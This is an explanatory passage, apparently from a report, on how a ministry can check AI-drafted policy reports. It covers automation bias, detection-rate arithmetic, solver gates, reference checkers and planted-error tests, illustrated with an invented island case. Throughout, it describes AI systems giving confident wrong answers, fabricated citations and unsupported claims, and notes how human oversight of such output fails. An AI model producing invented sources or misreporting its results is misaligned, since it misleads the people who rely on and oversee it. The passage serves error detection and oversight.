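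A draft also gives the reviewer an answer before they have thought about the question. An engineer asked how long the island's battery will last might estimate ten to twelve years. If the same engineer sees 15 years in a table, they are more likely to check whether 15 is possible, which it is, than to make their own estimate. Psychologists call the influence of a number someone has already seen "anchoring". It may be why the user in the land-use simulation kept the assistant's false remark about meat supply.

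Rare errors are harder to find than common ones because most doubts about a mostly correct report turn out to be unfounded. If six of a report's 200 checkable claims are wrong, a reviewer who queries 70% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones will send the analyst about 14 queries, about ten of them on correct claims. After several such reports, the reviewer may stop raising weaker doubts, some of which would have been justified. Long stretches without an error have a similar effect. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, a batch of 50 contains no errors about 22% of the time.

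Reviewers are also short of time. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms: "Oftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule." A reviewer in a hurry can still read every page but opens fewer of the sources.

Over several years, reviewers may lose the ability to catch errors. An analyst who has built cost tables by hand knows that suppliers sometimes quote a price for battery cells alone, but someone who has only ever approved an agent's tables may not know to ask. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that prolonged reliance on AI can erode the ability to judge its output, but that work is a conceptual framework and doesn't measure the loss. It is at least as plausible that some analysts will use the hours they save on routine tables to become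 better at checking the difficult parts.

### People who accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied an extreme form they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and set aside their own intuition and reasoning.

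Three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a battery and a charger cost $110 together, and the battery costs $100 more than the charger. Many people first think that the charger costs $10, but it costs $5. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot as often as they wanted. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), those with access to the chatbot didn't know that the researchers had programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

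PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants solved about 31% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong. According to the newsletter *The AI Mind Trick*, this was about 15 percentage points below the accuracy of people without a chatbot, while right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points. These figures imply that people solved about 46% of the puzzles alone and 71% with correct advice.

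Such a chatbot improves people's accuracy on average if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, the rate at which the 25-point gain when it is right offsets the 15-point loss when it is wrong (25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625). Above that rate, someone who only wants the answer is better off using it. But a reviewer's work matters most when the model is wrong, and in those cases people using the chatbot gave about a third fewer right answers than they would have alone.

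Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its advice was wrong, so a ministry would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among participants who trusted AI more, and less among those who enjoy thinking hard or are good at solving unfamiliar problems. In one experiment with 485 people, half of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without the time limit.

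A reviewer who can't tell whether a figure is right should say so, so that someone else can look it up. The experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that AI advice makes this less likely. People who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate.

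### What the older studies found

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a field experiment in which consultants from Boston Consulting Group did some tasks that the AI model of the time could handle and one that it only appeared able to handle. AI helped with the first type, but on the other task consultants with AI did worse than those without it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between the two types a "jagged frontier", because a task's difficulty for a person does little to predict whether AI can handle it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) includes the experiment in its table of studies on wrong AI output.

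The following year, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This can happen even when people correct some of the AI's mistakes. If a model gets 95 of 100 figures right, and the reviewer fixes three of the five wrong ones but changes four right ones to wrong ones, only 94 are right.

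Newer models have moved the boundary that Dell'Acqua and colleagues described, so a task the model failed in 2023 may be easy now. But the newer experiments show that people still miss errors. Shaw and Nave chose when the chatbot would be wrong, so better models don't make their result obsolete. Better models do make fewer errors, which helps most users but gives reviewers less practice in noticing them.

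The meta-analysis's average also covers a particular way of working, in which a person sees the AI system's answer and decides what to do with it. People and AI may do better if they look for errors separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. These AI reviewers added to what people had found, unlike the chatbot in the puzzle experiments, which replaced what people would have thought themselves.

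### How many errors remain

A report with 200 checkable claims, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, contains six errors on average. If the reviewer finds 70% of them, 1.8 remain. The chance that a particular claim is wrong and the reviewer misses it is 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.9%. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance that at least one remains somewhere in the report is

1 − (1 − 0.009)²⁰⁰ ≈ 84%

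Other detection rates give:

| Detection rate | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4.7 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 95% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

A reviewer would have to find more than 98% of the errors to bring the chance that any remain below 10%. A person reading a long report can't be expected to catch that many, so a reviewer who signs off on every figure as correct is nearly always too optimistic.

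Most errors don't matter much, though. If one in ten is material, the chance that a material error remains after a check that catches 70% of errors falls to about one in six. That may be acceptable for a background paper but too high for a decision on a $150 million cable.

Errors in AI-written reports are often related. An agent that confuses two price years may get 60 figures wrong at once. Imagine that this happens in one report out of ten and that the other nine contain no errors. The average is still six per report. What the ministry ends up with depends on whether the reviewer notices the wrong figures one at a time or either sees the common cause or misses it entirely:

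| Errors and detection | Reports with an error left | Errors left in each of those |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 84% | about 2 |
| 60 in one report, found one at a time | 10% | 18 |
| 60 in one report, all found or all missed | 3% | 60 |

The average is 1.8 errors per report in every row. In the last row, a ministry that published 100 reports would have 97 with no errors and three with 60 wrong figures each, probably including the main result. Related errors therefore make most reports more reliable but a few much worse. They are also easier to correct, because a reviewer who traces one wrong figure back to a shared cause, such as the wrong price year, can fix all 60.

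The middle row is less realistic than the other two, because anyone who finds 42 figures with the same fault will surely look for the rest.

If a second reviewer also finds 70% of errors, independently of the first, the average number of errors left falls from 1.8 to 0.54, and the chance that at least one remains falls from 84% to 42%. But the two reviewers may miss the same errors, and if they miss all the same ones, the second review adds nothing.

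*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that two of *Nature*'s human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for two AI reviewers. So a second person should add more new points than a second AI review. The low overlap also suggests that one human reviewer alone misses a lot, since each raised almost none of the other's points. But many peer review comments are matters of taste, so 3.4% isn't an estimate of how often two reviewers find the same factual error.

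### More drafts than people can review

The detection rate also depends on how much each reviewer has to read. If a reviewer has 40 hours for one report with 200 claims, they can spend 12 minutes on each claim. If an AI agent lets the ministry produce three such reports in the same week, the reviewer has only four minutes per claim. If tracing a claim to its source takes ten minutes, they can check only 240 of the 600 claims. Even if they catch every error in those 240, they will find only about 40% of all the errors, unless they can guess which claims are more likely to be wrong.

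The best data on such a change come from software. A study by He and colleagues followed a company that in June 2025 asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A colleague normally reviews each pull request before it becomes part of the product.

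The company reached its target after ten months. Its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
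| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes also grew, to about 310 for every 100 before. As a result, the number with written comments from a person rose from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment.

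Code quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human reviews, or the earlier human reviews may have caught few serious errors. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

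A company of this kind is also a favourable case. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and much of its code was new. Faulty software often crashes, fails an automatic test or annoys a customer, so an error the reviewer misses may still come to light within days, whereas a wrong elasticity in a report on fuel tax produces no comparable warning.

A small pilot shows a similar bottleneck in research. Farach et al. (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, asked teams to write an empirical paper with the help of Claude, ChatGPT and other tools. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together. Each member also worked in private sessions with a model, so colleagues didn't know how a result was produced. An assurer checking a report by five analysts could face the same difficulty.

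Checking a single paper thoroughly can be inexpensive. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 per study to reproduce work from ten leading economics journals, and about $750 per article for the data editor's work at the American Economic Association. This mostly pays for a person to confirm that the data and code produce the published numbers, and judging whether those numbers are right takes longer.

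### From the experiments to a ministry

None of these experiments measured how often civil servants catch errors in an AI-written policy report. The study by Brodeur and colleagues comes closest because it used trained researchers, real data and real mistakes, but people had made those mistakes. An AI system's errors may be harder to find because they come without the usual signs of haste, or easier because the same model tends to repeat them.

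A ministry's reviewers have some advantages over people in a laboratory. They can open the quotation behind a price, while participants in the puzzle experiments had to rely on reasoning or on the chatbot. Their names may also be on the report, which should make them more careful, although paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem in the experiment on "I don't know".

Reviewers doing routine work are at a disadvantage mainly because errors are rare. Every paper in the replication experiment contained known errors, and the organisers told the teams to search for them. The chatbot in the puzzle experiment was wrong far more often than a good model would be. Someone who reviews mostly correct reports every week has less reason to stay alert, so detection rates from the laboratory may be too high for routine work.

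The evidence carries over best to checking a single number against a document, because that task is much the same everywhere, and least well to questions on which even good reviewers may disagree, such as whether an agent chose sensible controls. Any detection rate given for policy work, including the 70% in the calculation above, is therefore an assumption until a ministry measures its own rate.

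### Can required oversight do harm?

Many laws and guidelines respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules can make matters worse. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't oversee algorithms as the rules require. The requirement then gives officials and the public a false sense of security, and helps governments justify faulty tools they might otherwise have rejected.

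The island's ministry could easily end up in this position. A member of parliament asks whether the ministry's new agent is reliable. The minister replies that an analyst reviews every report, and nobody asks how many errors the analyst finds. When a wrong figure later leads to a bad contract, the ministry blames the analyst, who had four minutes to check each claim. The vendor and the officials who bought the agent avoid most of the responsibility.

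Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would be able to examine and reject the agency's case.

One reply is that people sometimes oversee algorithms quite well. Green mentions contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to screen reports of child neglect. The staff were less likely to follow the scores when a technical fault had made them wrong. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) goes further and claims that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. It can't settle the matter, because with only 20 runs per condition it treats its results on how people and AI combine as exploratory.

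Another reply is that Green's criticism fits some tasks better than others. He is mainly concerned with algorithms that inform decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime. A judge has no document that contains the true answer to check a risk score against, whereas a reviewer can check a battery price against its source. But an estimate of how a tax will affect petrol sales is nearly as hard to check as a risk score.

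Even a weak check removes some errors, but Green points out that the oversight requirement may be the reason the government adopted the tool. Suppose a ministry's own analysts would have left four errors in a report, and the ministry replaces them with an AI system that makes six. It does so only because a reviewer will check the result. If the reviewer finds 70% of the errors, 1.8 remain and the ministry is better off than before. If the reviewer finds 22%, as the human-only teams did, 4.7 remain and the ministry is worse off, even though the reviewer did nothing wrong.

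The disagreement is therefore largely about detection rates, which an agency can measure, for example by hiding known errors in a few reports before it buys the system. Green's proposal would require such evidence. But a ministry that must prove its review works may take a year to adopt a tool that is already more accurate than its staff. And if the proof is hard to produce, some analysts will use a chatbot without telling anyone, so nobody will review the output as AI-written.

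## Checks that find errors in sources, numbers and model runs

A reviewer can find errors they would miss by only reading a report if they check its claims against the source documents, redo its calculations and rerun its models. Checking the sources first makes sense because recalculating a total wastes time if its inputs came from the wrong document.

### Splitting the text into claims

A sentence in a policy report often makes several claims. "Falling prices have made batteries cheaper than cables, at $300 per kilowatt-hour" contains three: that prices have fallen, that a battery costs $300 per kilowatt-hour, and that this makes it cheaper than a cable. A manufacturer's quotation can support only the $300 price. A reviewer who finds that figure in the quotation may mark the whole sentence as verified without checking the other two claims.

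A sentence that cites a source may combine several statements, include information that nobody would expect the source to contain, or describe the subject from a different angle. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) therefore restates the sentence as single claims before comparing them with the source. A reviewer can do the same by hand, using a table with one row per claim that lists the source, page and result.

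A list made from the text can't include anything the text leaves out, so before reading the report, the reviewer should write a second list of what it needs to contain. For the island's cable, the second list would include a survey of the bay and the price of the complete battery system.

### Opening the sources

The reviewer first confirms that each source exists. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) suggests testing whether the link or identifier works, whether the title and authors match, and whether several databases give the same details. A person should look at any reference that fails, because databases have gaps and unusual formatting can cause a false alarm. If a web search finds nothing, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) checks the cited pages of the journal volume. If those pages contain a different article, the reference is wrong, although the cause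 may be a typing error.

These steps can find fabricated references that an expert would believe. In the *Lancet* audit of medical papers, Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four databases. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, 18 of the 30 references checked in one urology paper were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow subject. Publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

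A cited source may exist but not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined the citations in AI agents' answers to biomedical research questions. Of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 citations to real papers, 41% fully supported the claim, 46% partly supported it and 13% pointed to the wrong paper. An AI judge gave these ratings after reading only titles and abstracts, so the full texts may support more of the claims. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 7.6%.

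AI models with web search can still cite sources that don't support their statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. It also cites research on the internal workings of a retrieval system, which found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

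The reviewer therefore has to find the passage, read the lines around it and compare it with the claim. For the battery quotation, the surrounding lines would have shown that $300 covered only the cells. Checking the passage takes longer than confirming that the document exists, and it can't reveal an error in the source itself. For example, anyone who checked a report's 19% loss against the *Nature* study on climate damage in 2024 would have found that the figures matched.

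### Recalculating the numbers

Units, totals and orders of magnitude take the least time to check. For example, a report might say that a fuel tax will raise $400 million a year on an island of 50,000 people. That is $8,000 a year per resident, so a reviewer can see that the figure is probably wrong without knowing the right one.

A more demanding check is to calculate the result by a second route. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* gives an example in which GPT-4o had to add up the power drawn by three electrical loads. It correctly reported 900 watts of active power, which does useful work, and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, which is what the wires must carry. It also reported 100 vars of reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. The three quantities are related like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the reactive power should be

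√(913.2² − 900²) ≈ 154.7

Adding up the reactive power of the loads gives the same answer. The first has none, the second draws 300 vars and the third supplies 145.3, which leaves 154.7. A reader who didn't recalculate would have little reason to doubt the round number next to three correct ones.

Some pairs of numbers can't both be right, whatever the data. For example, the tutorial's own results give an average absolute error of 351 kilowatts and a root-mean-square error of 280 for a conventional machine-learning model's 48-hour wind forecasts. Root-mean-square error gives more weight to large misses, so it can never be smaller than the average absolute error for the same forecasts. If two forecasts are off by 1 and 3, the average error is 2 and the root-mean-square error is 2.24. Every other entry in the table follows this rule. Perhaps someone swapped the two values, in which case the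 model's combined score is still right because it is their average.

Recalculation misses a wrong input, such as the cell price in the island's cost table, if both calculations use it. An independent check uses different data, such as the price a neighbouring island paid for a similar battery. If that price was $430 per kilowatt-hour, the reviewer would have a reason to check the quotation again.

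### Testing a model run

To check a model run, the reviewer needs the input files and code as well as the results. A balance check compares what goes into a system with what comes out. If a simulated battery starts and ends the year empty, takes in 100 megawatt-hours and returns 110, the model has created energy. The same check applies to mass, since water that flows into a reservoir must flow out, evaporate, leak away or stay there. These checks can find errors even when a model's results closely match measurements, as with the simulated motor in the Modelica study. However, a model can pass them while using demand figures for the wrong year.

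Extreme cases are useful because the reviewer often knows the answer in advance. With no battery, the simulated island must have the same shortage as today, and a fuel tax of zero must produce no predicted fall in petrol sales. A model that passes these tests can still be wrong for the battery sizes and tax rates the ministry is considering.

A sensitivity test changes an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes with it. In the island's cost table, the battery looked cheaper than the $150 million cable. The two options cost the same when

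battery price = $150 million ÷ 400,000 kWh = $375 per kWh

This is only 25% above the $300 in the table, so the recommendation depends heavily on the battery's price, and the reviewer can check that first. If the cable is 5% shorter or longer, the choice stays the same. Testing one assumption at a time can miss two moderate errors that change the result only when combined.

Finally, someone other than the analyst runs the recorded code on the recorded data. This catches reports whose numbers came from an earlier version of the model or from no run at all. It doesn't show that the code is right, because a rerun repeats any error in the code, such as leaving out the data for every February.

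If an analysis used an online language model, a rerun may give different results even if the original contained no error. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested how well AI systems detect false references. In one part of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Kim and colleagues attribute such shifts to changes in the online services. A ministry should therefore save the model's answers as well as the prompts and the model's version number.

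### Letting a solver calculate and a gate decide

Many of these checks can run automatically before a person sees the result. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* proposes a design with three parts. The language model interprets the request, plans the steps, calls the tools and explains the result. A trusted solver does all the calculations. A set of programmed tests, called a gate, then determines whether the system may report the answer.

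The gate checks whether the solution respects physical and operating limits, such as the maximum load on a power line, and whether every number in the model's text matches the solver's output within a set tolerance. If either check fails, the system can correct the setup and try again a limited number of times. After that, it must report the failure instead of giving a number.

One of the tutorial's experiments used 20 days of records from a charging site for electric cars, with a limit of 50 kilowatts. When GPT-4o wrote the schedule by itself, the average cost was $95, compared with $101 for the solver's schedule. But GPT-4o's schedule had an average peak of 77 kilowatts and left 209 kilowatt-hours of requested energy undelivered, compared with 28 for the solver. A manager who saw only the costs would have missed these failures and preferred GPT-4o's schedule. When GPT-4o called the solver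 instead, the results matched the solver's on all 20 days. According to the tutorial, this was expected because the solver did the optimising. The test shows that the language model passed on the request and reported the result without introducing an error.

A gate that checks an agent's work doesn't make the agent good at a difficult task. In another experiment, an agent tried to repair 39 simulated grids, most of which had faults such as overloaded lines. The researchers counted a repair only if a solver confirmed it, so an agent couldn't improve its score by claiming success. The agent fully repaired 17 grids, while a language model that could propose only one repair, without using a solver, fully repaired three.

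The gate also can't detect a wrong input, such as the battery's price of $300. The tutorial uses "trusted solver" to mean a tool with explicit assumptions and results that engineers can check, and it acknowledges that such a solver can be wrong.

### What remains without a solver

No solver can calculate exactly how much wind will blow tomorrow or how drivers will respond to a tax. For wind forecasts, the tutorial's gate could check only that the answer had the right number of values and that each was between zero and about 1,500 kilowatts, the turbine's maximum. With a simple prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's 48-hour forecasts were off by an average of 1,031 kilowatts, and a forecast that wrong can still pass the check. With a weather forecast and better instructions, the average error fell to 190 kilowatts, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew the actual power output.

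An analyst can test a forecasting method on past periods outside the model's training data, and report the typical error and a range. They can check a model's text labels against a validation sample. Neither method shows whether a particular forecast or label is right.

Claims about causes need other evidence. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), which discusses simulations of people and organisations, warns that a language model may suggest mechanisms that sound plausible but lack evidence or reverse cause and effect. It recommends comparing each important mechanism with the research literature, the knowledge of the people involved and outside experts' opinions, and recording why the analyst included it. If these sources disagree about how a fuel tax affects driving, the analysis should report a wide range of possible effects.

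### Showing experts where a model tends to be right

A reviewer can also learn which situations a model tends to fail in. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried this with a program that monitors the power grid in the eastern United States. The program classified each disturbance as either a sudden generator shutdown or something else, and was right 85% of the time.

*Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) describes a pilot in which a power-systems expert first studied 62 disturbances and saw which ones a program had misclassified. The researchers placed each error beside similar cases that the program had got right. The expert sorted the cases into groups and noticed that false alarms often had bumps, spikes or distortion in the signal.

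The expert then looked at 62 other disturbances without seeing the program's answers and estimated the chance that the program had classified each one correctly. For one signal with a large spike, the expert gave 60%, because the program had been right on three of the five similar cases in the first set. This part took three hours.

The program's own confidence scores significantly predicted when it would be right (p = 0.002), but the expert's estimates alone did not (p = 0.29). Averaging the two gave a smaller p-value (p < 0.001), while averaging in estimates from someone with no expertise in power systems brought no improvement. This suggests that the expert's estimates added useful information, but a smaller p-value doesn't prove that one score predicts better than another. The second set also contained only 14 errors, and only one expert took part.

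In a press release, PNNL (2023) described the results much more favourably, saying that the expert's input predicted the program's decisions much more accurately. According to the full text in Energy Daily's *Want better AI?* (2023), confidence scores were twice as accurate in some analyses when a person provided them. The pilot report doesn't support this for the expert's estimates alone. The release accompanied a later conference presentation, which may have included other analyses of the same 124 disturbances.

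The idea is still worth testing on policy work. A ministry could keep a file of the errors it has found in an agent's cost tables and have reviewers study them alongside similar, correct tables. Fallon and colleagues planned to improve the training by repeatedly testing experts on new cases and telling them the answers. PNNL also wants to apply an expert's scores to similar cases that no expert has seen.

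### How many claims to sample

If nobody has time to check every claim, a random sample can show whether a report has a serious problem. Suppose that a share q of the claims is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen claims are all right is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the reviewer needs to bring this down to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

| Share of claims that are wrong | Claims to check |
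|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If they recognise only 70%, they should multiply q by 0.7, and the number of claims to check at a 5% error rate rises from 59 to 85. The formula also assumes a long report or a large set of reports. In a report with 200 claims, ten of them wrong, checking 51 is enough because each claim the reviewer checks leaves fewer unchecked.

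Reviewers have to choose claims at random if they want to estimate how many errors the whole report contains. Checking the most doubtful claims may find more errors, but reviewers can't apply the error rate among those claims to the rest of the report.

The reviewer should use sensitivity tests to identify the material claims, check all of them, and then sample from the rest. If the island's recommendation depends on one battery price in a report with 200 claims, a random sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of including it. If the sample misses an error in that price, the reviewer could find no errors and still approve the wrong choice. When a sample does contain an error, the reviewer still has to look for others with the same cause among the unsampled claims.

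### Software that checks references

Looking up references is repetitive work that software can do in bulk. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model only to split a reference into title, authors, journal and year. Other software then looks for the closest match in an index of over 200 million papers, so the check doesn't rely on a model's judgement of whether a paper exists. *CiteAudit* (2026) adds a web search and a final judgement by an AI system, and reports better overall results than existing commercial and free tools.

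False alarms limit the usefulness of such software. Kim and colleagues tested checkers on references that were either genuine or faulty, counting both invented works and real works with wrong details as faulty. They consider a rate of about 2% realistic for the conferences they studied. At this rate, 1,000 references contain 20 faulty ones, and the published detection and false-alarm rates imply:

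| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
| Rule-based checker, then Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cut the number of references a person has to look up from 1,000 to 176, even though nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. It would miss two faulty references. The last row probably overstates how well the rule-based checker performs, because Kim and colleagues developed the checker alongside the test.

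GPT-5.1 raised so many false alarms with database search because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Real papers are often missing from a database, so Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases have no record of it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person. Without search, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of those from 2021 to 2023. False alarms may be more common in policy reports, which often cite government documents that academic databases don't cover.

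All these figures concern the details of a reference. A checker that looks only at these details would approve a citation to a real report even if the report contradicts the sentence citing it.

### A second model as reviewer

A language model can also look for errors in the analysis itself. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how many of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers AI systems could find. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system, for about 30 cents per paper. The commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Litvak also cites a similar test across eight scientific fields, in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

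*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they found. A system that had to retrieve the cited sources found by far the most citation errors in astrophysics. In machine learning, it did no better than the best single model, apparently because the models had already learned that literature in training.

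AI reviewers produce many comments for a person to sort through. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, about 51 per paper, while each paper contained ten planted errors. Many of the comments that weren't about planted errors may be right, because the original papers had weaknesses too, but Litvak didn't check them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tries to reduce this work by having GPT-5 look for objective errors, such as miscalculations, and then running it again to remove false alarms. *FLAWS* (2025) aims to have the model show human reviewers where a paper may have an error, so that they can judge it themselves.

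By 2026, such systems were finding errors that people had missed in real papers. Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review by a leading AI conference. The AI reviewers of *Nature* papers also made many correct points that the human reviewers had not raised. These are good reasons to use an AI reviewer alongside a person.

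### Errors that models share

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

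Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on panels of AI judges. The average correlation between the errors of their ten judges was 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would give the same information is

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

A ministry that asked ten models and got ten approvals would therefore have much weaker evidence than ten independent approvals would provide. Using a different type of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made errors in the same places, even when they came from different companies.

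Adding different models still helps. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but the general-purpose models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and all 11 systems together found 93. All 11 missed the other seven, although the chance of them all missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500 if they had missed errors independently.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would then ask whether they had measured other things and left out disappointing results, but no AI system flagged the gap. A person with a list of what the report should contain is better placed to notice such an omission than another model that reads only the text.

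Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find errors that the models share. A ministry could use old reports that its staff have checked thoroughly. It should also give the AI reviewer the original sources and a calculator. Without them, the reviewer can only assess whether a price seems plausible, and the model that wrote the report may have generated that price because it seemed plausible.

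### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

A ministry can measure its own detection rate by planting known errors in a copy of a report. If it plants 20 and the reviewer finds 14 of them, the detection rate is 70%. If the reviewer also finds seven real errors, the report probably contained about ten, of which three remain. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between one and eight real errors undetected.

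The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he also deleted information from the papers to make the test harder. He still notes that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones. He also used an AI system to match the reviewers' comments with the planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand. A ministry could make its planted errors more realistic by copying errors it has found in its own past reports, such as a cell price used in place of a system price, and by including some omissions.

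The same test works for people, AI reviewers and teams of both. It also shows which kinds of error each tends to miss, which a single detection rate would not show. Planting occasional errors might help keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. The ministry needs to list the planted errors and put them only in copies, so that none ends up in the published report.

### One paragraph, claim by claim

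Suppose an AI system has drafted this invented paragraph for the island's ministry:

> A 30-megawatt wind farm would run at 35% of its capacity on average, according to the 2023 Island Wind Atlas, and produce 92 gigawatt-hours a year. This would save 23 million litres of diesel, based on a 2022 article by Marsh and Okafor, and 6,200 tonnes of CO₂. The wind farm would cost $75 million, including 20 years of maintenance, or $41 per megawatt-hour. Power through the planned cable would cost $90, so the ministry should build the wind farm.

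The reviewer splits it into claims and checks each one:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The farm runs at 35% of capacity | Open the atlas | It gives 35% for the mainland coast and 28% for the island |
| It produces 92 GWh a year | 30 MW × 8,760 hours × 35% | The arithmetic is right, but 28% gives 73.6 GWh |
| Marsh and Okafor wrote the article | Search the databases, then open the cited journal pages | No database lists it, and the pages contain a different article |
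| The farm saves 23 million litres of diesel | Use the power station's records, which show 4 kWh per litre | Right for 92 GWh, but 73.6 GWh saves 18.4 million litres |
| It saves 6,200 tonnes of CO₂ | Multiply the litres by 2.7 kg | Ten times too low for 23 million litres. The corrected figure is about 50,000 tonnes |
| It costs $75 million | Open the supplier's offer | Right |
| Its power costs $41 per MWh | Recalculate from the cost and output | The calculation leaves out interest |
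| Power through the cable costs $90 | Open the mainland supplier's offer | Right |

The draft divided $75 million by 20 years of output, as if the ministry could borrow for free. At an interest rate of 7%, repaying $75 million over 20 years costs about $7.1 million a year. The cost per megawatt-hour then depends on both corrections:

| | 35% of capacity | 28% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No interest | $41 | $51 |
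| 7% interest | $77 | $96 |

If the reviewer had corrected only one of the two errors, the wind farm would still have looked cheaper than the cable's $90, but with both corrected it costs more. Although the invented article may be the most embarrassing error, it doesn't affect the comparison because the power station's records support the same conversion from electricity to diesel. The CO₂ figure has the largest proportional error. It doesn't affect the cost comparison either, but it could matter if the ministry puts a price on emissions.

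The reviewer also checks the paragraph against the other list, of what the report should contain, and finds one more problem. The ministry had asked how to cover a shortage on winter evenings, but the paragraph gives only the wind farm's output for a whole year. The reviewer sends the paragraph back with the corrected costs and asks for an hour-by-hour simulation of the winter.

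## Invented sources in official documents, and the rules on who must check

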